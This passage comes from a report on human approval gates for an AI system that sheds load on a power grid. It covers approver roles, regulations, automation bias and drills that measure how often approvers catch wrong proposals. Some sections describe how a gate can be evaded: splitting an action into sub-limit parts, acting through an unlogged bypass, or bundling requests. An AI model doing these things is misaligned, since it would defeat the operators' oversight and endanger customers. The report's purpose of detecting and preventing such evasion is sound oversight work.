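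The approver can instead approve a bounded rule in advance. At 13:30, the AI system might propose that breakers 31 and 32 open once, disconnecting at most 10 megawatts, if line 7 fails before 18:00 while line 8 is above 90 per cent of its limit. The independent program tests the rule against the range of flows forecast for the afternoon, and the approver has half an hour to consider it. If the approver accepts the rule and the conditions occur, a simple automatic switch called a relay carries it out. The AI system makes no decision in those ten seconds. The rule can be used only once, and someone has to review what happened before approving another.

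Grid operators already accept advance approval for some automatic actions. In conventional automatic load shedding, relays disconnect blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls too far, starting at about 49 hertz in continental Europe. Engineers approve the settings long beforehand, so nobody has to approve each disconnection. The relays are easy to test because they depend on few measurements and always respond to the same reading in the same way.

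The conventional relays are also crude, because a relay disconnects the same customers whether they are using a lot of power or very little. If rooftop solar panels in a district are producing more than the district consumes, disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. An AI system can choose districts to suit the afternoon's conditions, but its choice depends on forecasts and far more data, any of which could be wrong. The conventional relays should therefore stay in place, with settings the AI system can't change. Engineers also have to check that a new rule doesn't disconnect customers the relays depend on, or the relays will have less load to shed when the frequency falls.

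A rule that lets the AI system pick the district during the ten seconds is much harder to approve, because the approver would be accepting choices nobody has seen. It could be reasonable if the list contained only districts the operator would be willing to disconnect in any case. Otherwise, the AI system should not be involved in decisions this fast.

### Making the first action smaller

An operator can run small trials to see the AI system act before an emergency. It could let the system disconnect one megawatt at a factory that has agreed to the trial when demand is low, such as at 4 a.m. on a mild Sunday. It could also let the system try a reversible switching action while every line has spare capacity, with someone ready to undo it. Each trial should go through the whole gate, including approval, to expose any faults in the process.

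A successful trial shows that the permission works, the breaker opens and the readings come back. It doesn't show that the AI system would choose the right district in a heatwave, because that is a different use class and the trial involved no difficult choice. Even if the trial counted in full, one success would only lower the assessors' upper limit on the failure probability from 2 per cent to about 1.8 per cent.

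A failure is much more informative. On the assessors' worst-case assumption, a single wrong action would make it more than 99.9 per cent likely that the safety claim is false. Learning this would be worth an hour's lost production at the factory.

The approver can also reduce the size of a first action in a real emergency. In the July case, the AI system could disconnect the 18 megawatts in three blocks of 6, with the actual flow compared to the predicted flow after each block. If the flow doesn't fall as predicted after the first block, the gate stops the action with only a third of the customers disconnected. This adds a few minutes, which is acceptable when the line has half an hour left. But the comparison catches only some kinds of mistakes. It would miss the wrong choice of district on the same line, because the flow would still fall as predicted.

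### Stale approvals, bypasses and bundled requests

Even a well-built gate can become ineffective because of how people use it. An approval becomes stale if the task or the grid changes after someone gives it. Surapani and colleagues point out that this can happen before a permission expires, which is why the permission in the example depends on the state of the grid as well as the time. They also warn that if permissions lapse too often, people get tired of renewing them and start to grant broad ones that the system remembers. The limits on changes in flow should therefore be wide enough that ordinary fluctuations don't end the permission.

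A control room needs two kinds of emergency bypass. One lets an operator take manual control from the AI system. It should always be quick and need nobody's permission, and CISA wants the method written into emergency procedures. The other bypasses the gate and lets the AI system act without approval. It should be difficult to use, with two people needed to start it, an alarm while it is active and an automatic end after perhaps 30 minutes. If a single switch did both, an operator trying to take over from the AI system could mistakenly let it act without approval.

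When one request bundles several actions, an approver who sees twelve routine switching orders may not notice that the thirteenth disconnects a district. Some bundles are necessary, because stopping a switching sequence halfway can be unsafe. The gate should accept a bundle only if every action belongs to the same use class and the sequence has marked points where it can safely stop.

A system can also split one large action into several small ones that each stay below the limit. Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements, and found that the least developed was the one limiting the combined effect of separately authorised actions. They focused mainly on information, where it is hard to measure how much a system has learned from several individually harmless files. Megawatts are easier because the gate can add them up and apply the 20-megawatt limit to each hour's total.

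All of these leave traces in the log.

| Problem | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Stale approval | Proposal 212 approved at 14:09 on snapshot 4471; command sent at 14:31 on snapshot 4498 |
| Bypass of the gate | Breaker 31 opened at 02:07; requested by the AI system; no permission number |
| Bypass left on | Gate bypass started at 02:05; emergency ended at 04:00; bypass ended at 09:40 |
| Bundled request | Permission 88 covers 13 commands in two use classes; approved after 20 seconds |
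| Split action | Four permissions for 10 megawatts each on the same line within an hour |

A command that bypasses the gate won't appear in the gate's log. Substations keep their own records of when breakers open, so someone has to check those records for operations missing from the gate's log. With 12 demands a year, a person can do this the morning after each one.

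## Choosing who approves, and what the rules require

Two people should give approval before the AI system sheds load for the first time. Months ahead, someone accountable for the risk decides whether the system may enter service for that class of use. Later, when the system proposes to shed load, the operator on shift decides whether it may carry out that specific proposal. Because both decisions are called "approval", a company can easily treat one as a substitute for the other.

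### Service approval and live approval

Service approval is permission to put the system into service, and live approval is permission for one action on the real grid. If a company treats service approval as covering both, nobody checks the state of the grid on the day of the action. If it relies on live approval alone, a shift operator has 14 minutes to judge a year of test results.

| | Service approval | Live approval |
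|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | The executive who answers for outages | The operator on shift |
| When | Before the AI system can send any command in the use class | After a proposal arrives and before its deadline |
| What they must know | The evidence file, the worst case, the untested conditions, and how well the control room copes without the AI system | Whether conditions lie inside the operating envelope, what the action will do, and whether the fallback is ready |
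| What they may refuse | A use class, a version of the system, or a limit such as 20 megawatts | The action, or its size |
| What they may not do | Order the shift operator to approve | Widen the envelope, or approve an action in a use class that isn't in service |

In the example, the executive agreed in May that the system could propose shedding up to 20 megawatts at temperatures up to 40 degrees. The executive knew that the system had never faced a live demand for load shedding in severe weather, which is why the approval gate exists. In July the shift operator can rely on the executive's assessment of the tests and still refuse a proposal, perhaps because a repair crew is working on the district's other supply line. A reasonable doubt should be enough to refuse, since nobody can prove a proposal wrong in 14 minutes. The operator can write down the reason afterwards. If several refusals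 have the same reason, the executive should probably narrow the envelope.

The Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, a self-assessment for grid operators, could help an executive prepare the service approval. It scores the risk of a proposed use of AI from 1 to 45 and covers nine kinds of consequence. After the first phase, managers have enough information to decide whether to go ahead. They also check whether the company has set thresholds for moving the project forward. But *COGNITO* has no mandatory checklist of controls, so the company must decide which gaps justify refusal.

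### Keeping the approvers independent of the schedule

A project manager who has promised to switch the system on by 1 June has a reason to skip the gate, even though in the example it costs $0.3 million on the first action and prevents $0.7 million of expected loss. The delay and the refusals make the project look bad, while nobody sees the prevented loss, which would have fallen on the company and its customers.

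Therefore, neither approver should report to the project manager or have a bonus that depends on the launch date. The executive should still consider how a delay would harm the grid, such as by causing another summer of manual load shedding, but not the project team's embarrassment at missing a date.

A US military memo of 28 September 2026 puts pressure on approvers so that defences against drones reach troops faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Each approval hurdle gets an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if an approver doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's front office.

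Giving each request a named owner and a deadline would suit a grid company too, since it keeps requests from going unread. But if only refusals need a signed explanation, approving becomes the easier choice, so a grid company should ask for written reasons for both approvals and refusals.

The power to waive a gate needs the same separation. The US Department of Homeland Security recently let its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its internal AI policy, including bans, if the waiver is lawful and the officer documents the reasons. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the same official can approve uses of AI. In a control room, a person with both powers could approve a system and then waive the conditions of that approval when they became inconvenient.

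### One approver or two

In the example, one approver catches 70 per cent of wrong proposals. If a second approver is just as good, decides independently and can also refuse, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. But they also wrongly refuse almost 8 per cent of good proposals, compared with 4 per cent for one approver, which raises the cost of wrong refusals from $0.1 million to about $0.2 million.

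Two people in the same room are unlikely to be fully independent. They may miss the same fact because they are looking at the same screen, which omits it. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking. The table compares these cases without counting any losses from delay.

| Arrangement | Wrong proposals caught | Gate saves | Wrong refusals cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
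| One approver | 70% | $0.70m | $0.10m | $0.60m |
| Two, fully independent | 91% | $0.91m | $0.20m | $0.71m |
| Two, where the screen hides half of what one approver misses | 82% | $0.82m | $0.20m | $0.63m |
| Two, each catching 50% because they rely on each other | 75% | $0.75m | $0.20m | $0.55m |

Even in the best case, the second approver adds only about $0.11 million in value, and a few minutes of extra delay could cancel that out. If relying on each other cut each person's catch rate to 45 per cent, the two together would catch no more than one careful person working alone.

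Requiring a second approver also makes it more likely that approval never comes. If each approver independently fails to answer 1 request in 50, about 1 request in 25 will lack at least one answer. At that rate, the gate in the example would be worse than no gate if it held the action whenever an answer was missing.

It makes sense to require two people for service approval, where a few days' delay does little harm, and one for most live approvals. If a use class is dangerous enough to need two live approvers, they should check different things. For example, the shift operator could check the grid while an engineer checks the proposal against the evidence file. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's.

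### Start-up approval in chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Section 1910.119 of the US federal workplace rules, which covers process safety, requires an employer to carry out a pre-startup safety review before highly hazardous chemicals enter a new plant, or a modified plant if the change is big enough to alter its written safety information. The review must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures are in place for operation, maintenance and emergencies, and that the workers involved have finished their training. For a new plant, the employer must also have done a hazard analysis and resolved or carried out its recommendations, while a modified plant must meet the rules on management of change.

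Much of this list would work for a service approval. The executive can check that the installed model is the one engineers tested and that every shift has practised refusing a proposal. Checking that the equipment matches its design would not work, because no specification fully covers an AI system's behaviour.

Under section 52.103 of the US nuclear regulations, a company with a combined construction and operating licence may not run the reactor until an outside body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in the licence. The licence also lists the inspections, tests and analyses that must supply the evidence. The company therefore knows the criteria before it has any results, and cannot relax them afterwards to fit those results. A grid company could likewise write down its criteria for service approval before testing begins.

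The commission made this finding for Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia on 3 August 2022. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 6 March 2023 and entered commercial operation on 31 July. Between the finding and commercial operation, staff loaded fuel and raised the power in stages, comparing measurements with predictions.

Nuclear rules also provide a model for live approval. Section 50.54 generally lets only licensed operators handle a reactor's controls. Staff may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. They need that consent every time, so the rule is stricter than one that requires approval only before the first use.

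Engineers can use reactor physics to predict how the plant should respond at each stage, and they stop if it responds differently. There is no comparable prediction for checking an AI system's choice of district. The owners of a reactor or a chemical plant can also postpone start-up for a month if they have doubts, whereas an overloaded line may leave only half an hour to decide.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

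The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before operational use.

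Before development, the officials mostly verify designs and plans. For example, the design must let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and the plans must include realistic tests. Before fielding, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's possible countermeasures, and must have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need adequate training and an interface they can readily understand. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's environment, data and use that could make it fail, and lawyers must have completed a review.

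An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. This resembles the idea of a use class. A grid company could adapt the list by replacing "targets" with "districts" and "missions" with "types of action".

The directive has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles, where an attack may leave no time for a person to decide. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

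It is hard to tell how well the review works. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that no programme had yet needed to go through it, either because none met the criteria or because officials had granted waivers. Later that year, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

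CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Anyone who wants to copy the directive will need to check whether a new version has replaced the one from January 2023. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

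Rules also need staff to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

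For a power grid, the directive is a model only for approving a system to enter service. It covers only weapons, and it doesn't require anyone to approve a fielded weapon's first engagement. A grid company also can't black out a real city as a test, whereas the army can fire a weapon at dummy targets on a range.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Neither the EU AI Act, nor the international agencies' guidance, nor North America's grid reliability standards require a person to approve an AI system's first live action.

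The AI Act classes two of the main uses covered here as high-risk. One is AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, or in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The other is AI that evaluates emergency calls, or dispatches or prioritizes ambulances, police or firefighters. A system that sheds load to protect equipment probably counts as a safety component. A system that only finds cheaper switching arrangements may not, unless its failure could endanger people or property.

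Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, recognise the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

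None of this requires anyone to wait for approval. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. Live monitoring with an override could satisfy Article 14. Requiring approval before first use would be another way to comply, especially since the oversight measures can include built-in limits that the system can't override.

Article 14 requires confirmation for one kind of system, AI that identifies people remotely from faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act could have applied the same rule to AI used for electricity or ambulances, but it doesn't.

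Suppliers must also assess their system's conformity with the Act before selling it. For electricity and emergency dispatch, they can generally do this themselves. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how many high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. This requirement covers emergency dispatch but not critical infrastructure. It is the nearest the Act comes to service approval by the user, but the user only has to complete the assessment and notify the authorities, who don't have to approve anything.

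These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the first of the high-risk duties, including those for infrastructure and dispatch, to 2 December 2027. Most systems already in use on that date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually comply anyway. A grid company that installs an AI system in 2027 may therefore have no duty under Article 14 when the system first acts, or for years afterwards.

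### The agencies' guidance

The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 comes closer to calling for human approval before an AI system first acts, but it is voluntary. It advises infrastructure owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI system's response. It also advises that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in such settings.

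When an AI system only makes recommendations, CISA suggests putting them through the company's existing procedure for managing changes. For systems that rewrite the instructions controlling equipment, it suggests points where a person must intervene. Safety thresholds or readings from other sensors could trigger these interventions. CISA doesn't treat a system's first action differently from later ones.

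The guidance also helps a service approver negotiate with a supplier. Owners should be able to switch AI features off, and suppliers should tell them about signs that the AI can advise or act improperly. CISA acknowledges that international technical standards for AI mostly fit office computing better than industrial equipment, so an executive can't simply ask for a certificate that the system is safe to run a grid.

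### North American grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its credentials standard, PER-003, requires companies to staff real-time control positions with NERC-certified operators. Uncertified staff may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. Requiring human approval before an AI system first acts treats the system roughly like these uncertified staff. But the standard refers to personnel, so it doesn't clearly apply to software.

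The training standard PER-005 requires companies to verify at least once that each operator can perform every local task on which the grid's reliability depends. A company must therefore check that a person can shed load, but the standard does not require the same check for an AI system.

Other standards assign authority. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to act, directly or by instructing others, to keep its part of the grid reliable. Recipients must follow an instruction unless it is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC defines these instructions as commands from operating personnel. The emergency standard, EOP-011, calls for plans that include load shedding under an operator's control. These rules are written on the assumption that a person is in charge, but they do not forbid automatic action.

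NERC's cyber-security standards contain something like service approval. For the more important control systems, a company has to authorise and document changes to the installed software. This check is meant to keep out tampering and security flaws, so an AI system could pass it and still be bad at choosing districts. A grid company could add the evidence file to the same procedure instead of creating a separate one.

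### Responsibility when an approved action goes wrong

Suppose the shift operator approves proposal 212 and a hospital loses power because its generator was under repair. The company is usually legally liable for its employees' mistakes at work, and NERC's penalties apply to companies. A court applying negligence law would also ask whether the company's precautions were reasonable. The supplier may share the liability. In the EU, a new product liability law covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a factory couldn't claim for lost production.

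Inside the company, responsibility should depend on who could have prevented the mistake. If the screen showed the generator's repair notice and the shift operator overlooked it, the operator is responsible. If the notice never reached the control room, whoever runs the notice system is responsible. If the AI system ranked the hospital too low in conditions that no test had covered, the executive is responsible, having accepted that gap when giving service approval. If the supplier changed the model without telling the company, the supplier should be responsible. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that giving decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. The company should therefore agree on this division in writing before the system enters service.

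A simpler rule would hold whoever approves an action responsible for all of it. The Pentagon has similar rules for software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, people must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and development teams remain fully accountable for the code. That is reasonable for programmers, who can usually test code before releasing it, but it would be unfair to a shift operator with 14 minutes and no way to test the model.

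*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors didn't charge Uber. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers.

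A gate could work the same way. A manager who expects the AI system to fail eventually may want a signature on file more than a careful check. In the example, an approver who catches only 10 per cent of wrong proposals prevents $0.1 million of expected loss at a cost of $0.3 million, so the gate would lose money while making the company look careful. The company can find out whether it has such a gate by measuring the catch rate in exercises and checking whether anyone has ever refused a proposal without being penalised.

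Fear of blame can also stop people from acting when they should. American and Canadian investigators concluded that operators could have prevented the August 2003 blackout by shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron early enough. They recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. A shift operator who follows the written procedure needs the same protection when approving or refusing an AI system's proposal, even if the decision turns out to be wrong.

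## Making the approver's decision a real check

If the approver accepts every proposal, the gate costs $0.2 million in delay each time and prevents nothing, although the log still shows a named person's approval beside every action. In the grid example, the approver has to catch more than 30 per cent of wrong proposals for the gate to be worth its cost. The 70 per cent catch rate in the example is an assumption, and experiments with people who received wrong advice from a computer suggest the true figure could easily be lower.

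### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people do this because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the machine's judgement is better than their own. Aviation research on automation that predates modern AI found that people acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems the automation failed to flag. An approval gate can help only with wrong advice, because an AI system that doesn't notice a problem such as an overload sends no proposal.

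Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. On a flight to Hamburg, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport, and they had to choose another. The software recommended Hanover to 16 of them. Hanover looked sensible, except that many other planes bound for Hamburg would go there too. The software ignored traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what its table showed. Eight of the 16 consulted the software only after the airport had closed, and six of them chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. The other eight had also seen its hints about nearby airports earlier in the flight, and three of them made the same mistake. Of eight pilots who had the same flight data but no AI, only one made it.

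The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Pilots who consulted the software only after the closure were six times as likely to make the mistake as pilots without AI, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 39. But the pilots were experts and had no time pressure in this scenario. If approvers caught only 2 in 8 wrong proposals, the gate in the grid example would lose about $50,000 each time.

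In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors gave a wrong answer 66 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, only slightly less often than paid online participants (76 per cent). Some would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions.

Other experiments report much lower rates, partly because they count something different. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent). In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to a wrong AI identification in 9.0 per cent of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9 per cent. These figures leave out people who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing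 its advice, and the 560 medical assessments include many in which the AI was right. A gate's catch rate has to be a share of wrong proposals alone, with every wrong proposal that gets through counted as a miss, whatever the reason.

Some evidence suggests that people are harder to mislead when doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. This is encouraging for grid operators, although the pilots who chose Hanover were also experts.

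### Studies of grid operators

The studies of grid operators who use AI advice are very small, and none provides a usable catch rate. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, tested GridOptions with its entire user group, eight senior operators at TenneT. All eight completed 11 small tasks in the control room, though four operators asked for some help. Their average trust score on a questionnaire was 69 out of 100.

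Three of the eight then used the tool more freely. They rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and the workload at zero, but the researchers had picked two of the three for doing so well on the earlier tasks. No task included poor advice from the tool, so the trial shows that operators can use the screen but not whether they would notice a mistake. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing that next.

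*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a more demanding test, tried out at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. An early AI tool recommended how to keep a simulated grid within its limits if it lost a piece of equipment. The researchers recorded how long the operator took, how much they changed on the grid and how far it still exceeded its limits. They also measured how much the time between heartbeats varied, because this variation tends to fall as mental effort rises. A control room could use the same measures, but this trial had only one participant.

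*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports two sessions in which TenneT operators were asked to think aloud. As the time to act approached, forecasts became more certain but time pressure rose. These findings informed the design of new screens, but the study didn't test whether operators could spot wrong advice.

Experiments in other simulated control rooms are larger but often lack experienced operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated chemical plant with four groups of 23 people, one of which had AI support. Most participants were master's students, and the average age was 25.

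More evidence may come from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's evaluation plan has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, and covers trust, workload and user experience, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. An operator should also measure how often approvers catch the AI's mistakes, because people can like and trust a tool whose mistakes they never notice.

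### Little fatigue, but little practice

Approval fatigue is unlikely in a control room with 12 requests a year. The bigger problem is lack of practice. If five shift teams share the requests equally, each team handles two or three overloads a year and has to shed load in severe weather about once in five years. So when the AI system first proposes to shed load in a heatwave, the approver may never have made that decision without the system.

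The pilots were in a similar position, having made a median of 1.5 diversions in their careers. Someone who has rarely made a decision may have no firm view to compare with the machine's recommendation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link over-reliance to harder tasks. A rare request probably gets more attention than a routine one, but that helps little if the approver doesn't know what a bad choice of district looks like.

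Simulator training can provide some of the missing experience. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes sessions at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for operators from four utilities. During a simulated event, the trainer asked them what had changed, what state the grid was in and what they expected next. The laboratory has also designed training in which operators compare cases that an AI tool classified correctly with cases it got wrong. For load shedding, operators could similarly study the AI system's known failures before the summer. They should also practise shedding load without the AI system, partly because manual skill fades.

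Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that GridOptions should alert operators when it recommends an action they haven't seen before. A gate can easily do this because it already determines the use class. The alert would remind the approver that the AI system's good record with rerouting is little evidence that it will handle load shedding well.

### What the approval screen should show

In the July case, the gate receives a proposal to disconnect 18 megawatts, and the approver has from 14:02 until 14:16 to answer. The approver could use those 14 minutes as follows.

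| Time | What the screen shows | What the approver does |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The overloaded line, current flows, weather, repair notices and the use class, but no proposal | Enters a preferred action |
| 14:05 | The approver's choice, the AI system's proposal and the manual remedy, with the main points for and against each | Compares them |
| 14:07 | Predicted flows and affected customers, the result of the independent check and a list of what it didn't cover | Looks for anything missing |
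| 14:09 to 14:16 | Equally prominent buttons to approve, refuse or ask for a smaller action | Decides |

The buttons to refuse or ask for a smaller action should work from 14:05 on, so that an approver who spots an obvious mistake doesn't have to wait.

The best-supported choice is to make the approver commit to an action before seeing the proposal. In their review of earlier experiments, Zhang and colleagues call this and similar methods effective, though people dislike them. Their own results are consistent with this, since eight pilots consulted the software only after the airport had closed, and the only two of them who thought of traffic had both put the recommendations aside to think for themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want GridOptions to let operators enter their own plans and compare them with the software's. In the real-time design by Koster and colleagues, the operator specifies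 the region and a time limit before the AI starts its search.

This method takes three minutes and won't catch every mistake. If a hospital's generator is under repair and neither the approver nor the AI system has that information, both may choose the same district, and the agreement will make the approver more confident.

There is less evidence for showing the approver several options. The developers of GridOptions say that presenting evidence for and against a range of options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but their trial with the eight operators didn't test this. The pilots' software recommended up to three airports, and nine of the 16 pilots who received recommendations still chose the top one. A list may therefore help only if the software doesn't rank it and some options come from elsewhere, such as the manual remedy. It should also be short, because Viebahn and colleagues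 found that too many unfamiliar strategies can overload operators.

Operators need the predicted consequences in one place. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the quick overview of relevant information was the system's main benefit. Seventeen asked what the software had taken into account, for example whether the flight time to an airport included the approach. The approval screen should therefore show what was and wasn't checked, for example "Power flows checked. Hospital generators not checked." A plain green tick might lead a hurried approver to assume that someone had checked everything.

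Colours can also mislead. The pilots' software marked slightly wet runways in red, and many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. GridOptions marks flows above certain warning levels in yellow and red, which makes sense if operators agree that those levels matter. NESO judged that the user interfaces of such switching tools were underdeveloped for control rooms, so an operator probably can't rely on a supplier's standard screen.

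Refusing should take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. In a control room, most of the extra work comes after the refusal. An approver who has to devise a manual remedy from scratch has a strong incentive to accept the proposal, which is another reason to start preparing the remedy at 14:02.

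A guaranteed minimum time for the decision also helps, though perhaps less than expected. When the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked under time pressure, wrong advice overturned their correct judgements about as often as it did without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth. More time might therefore make mistakes smaller without making them less frequent. The pilots had as much time as they wanted for the Hamburg decision, and nine of the 16 with recommendations still missed the traffic. In the July case, the approve button stays inactive until 14:09, which gives the approver time to check but doesn't ensure that they do.

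### When explanations make things worse

An explanation can make a wrong proposal more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues report that explanations have mixed results and often lead people, even experts, to trust an AI system blindly. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites research that links more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance, where people accept more of the AI's advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Some research has found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that the necessary conditions are common in practice.

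The kind of explanation seems to matter. In the tutoring experiment, highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance. For a grid operator, it would make sense to replace a fluent paragraph of reasons with a few facts the approver can check, such as "no hospital in this district" next to a map of hospitals. The approver then has a chance of noticing if the AI system is wrong about the hospital.

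### Measuring the catch rate

Live approvals include too few wrong proposals for an operator to learn how often approvers catch them. Even if the AI system fails 2 per cent of the time, a system called on 12 times a year will make only about one wrong proposal every four years. To measure how often approvers catch errors, someone has to create wrong proposals and see whether approvers stop them.

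*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills in which an investigator secretly adds mistakes to an AI system's advice, and a person passes by noticing and rejecting them. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send their staff. The paper doesn't report a trial. Hunter and colleagues say that surprise drills during normal work are the most realistic, but that if a mistake could be catastrophic, drills should be confined to a training environment. That rules out drills on a live grid, where a false proposal could disconnect a real district or distract the approver from a real overload.

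The planted mistakes should be serious enough to matter but not obvious, and they should be ones that would reach the approver. In the grid example, a proposal to shed 30 megawatts is a poor test because the gate would reject it automatically. The trainers use known failures and gaps from the evidence file to create 20 wrong proposals of four kinds.

| Planted mistake | Where the approver could find it | Planted | Caught |
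|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's generator is under repair | Repair notice | 5 | 5 |
| A frozen sensor makes load shedding look necessary | Age of the reading | 5 | 4 |
| Flow readings contradict each other, so the case is outside the envelope | Readings from neighbouring lines | 5 | 3 |
| Another district would suffer much less harm | Comparison of the options | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 20 | 14 |

The approvers caught 14 of 20 cases, or 70 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 46 to 88 per cent. The result of the cost test differs between the two ends of that range.

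| Catch rate | Net value if the AI system fails 2% of the time | Net value if it fails 1% of the time | Break-even failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | +$0.16m | −$0.07m | 1.30% |
| 70% | +$0.40m | +$0.05m | 0.86% |
| 88% | +$0.58m | +$0.14m | 0.68% |

If the AI system fails 2 per cent of the time, which is the assessors' worst case, the gate is worth its cost at every catch rate in the interval. If it fails 1 per cent of the time, which is about the average if the assessors consider every rate in their range equally likely, the gate would lose money at the low end of the interval. If the approver caught 56 of 80 planted mistakes, the interval would narrow to roughly 59 to 80 per cent, but at a 1 per cent failure rate the gate would still lose a little money at the low end.

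The results for each kind of mistake are even less certain, since catching 2 out of 5 could come from a true catch rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. They can still suggest what to fix, and here the trainers might ask whether the screen makes districts too hard to compare. The trainers should also look at each person's results, because the average could be 70 per cent even if one operator catches hardly anything.

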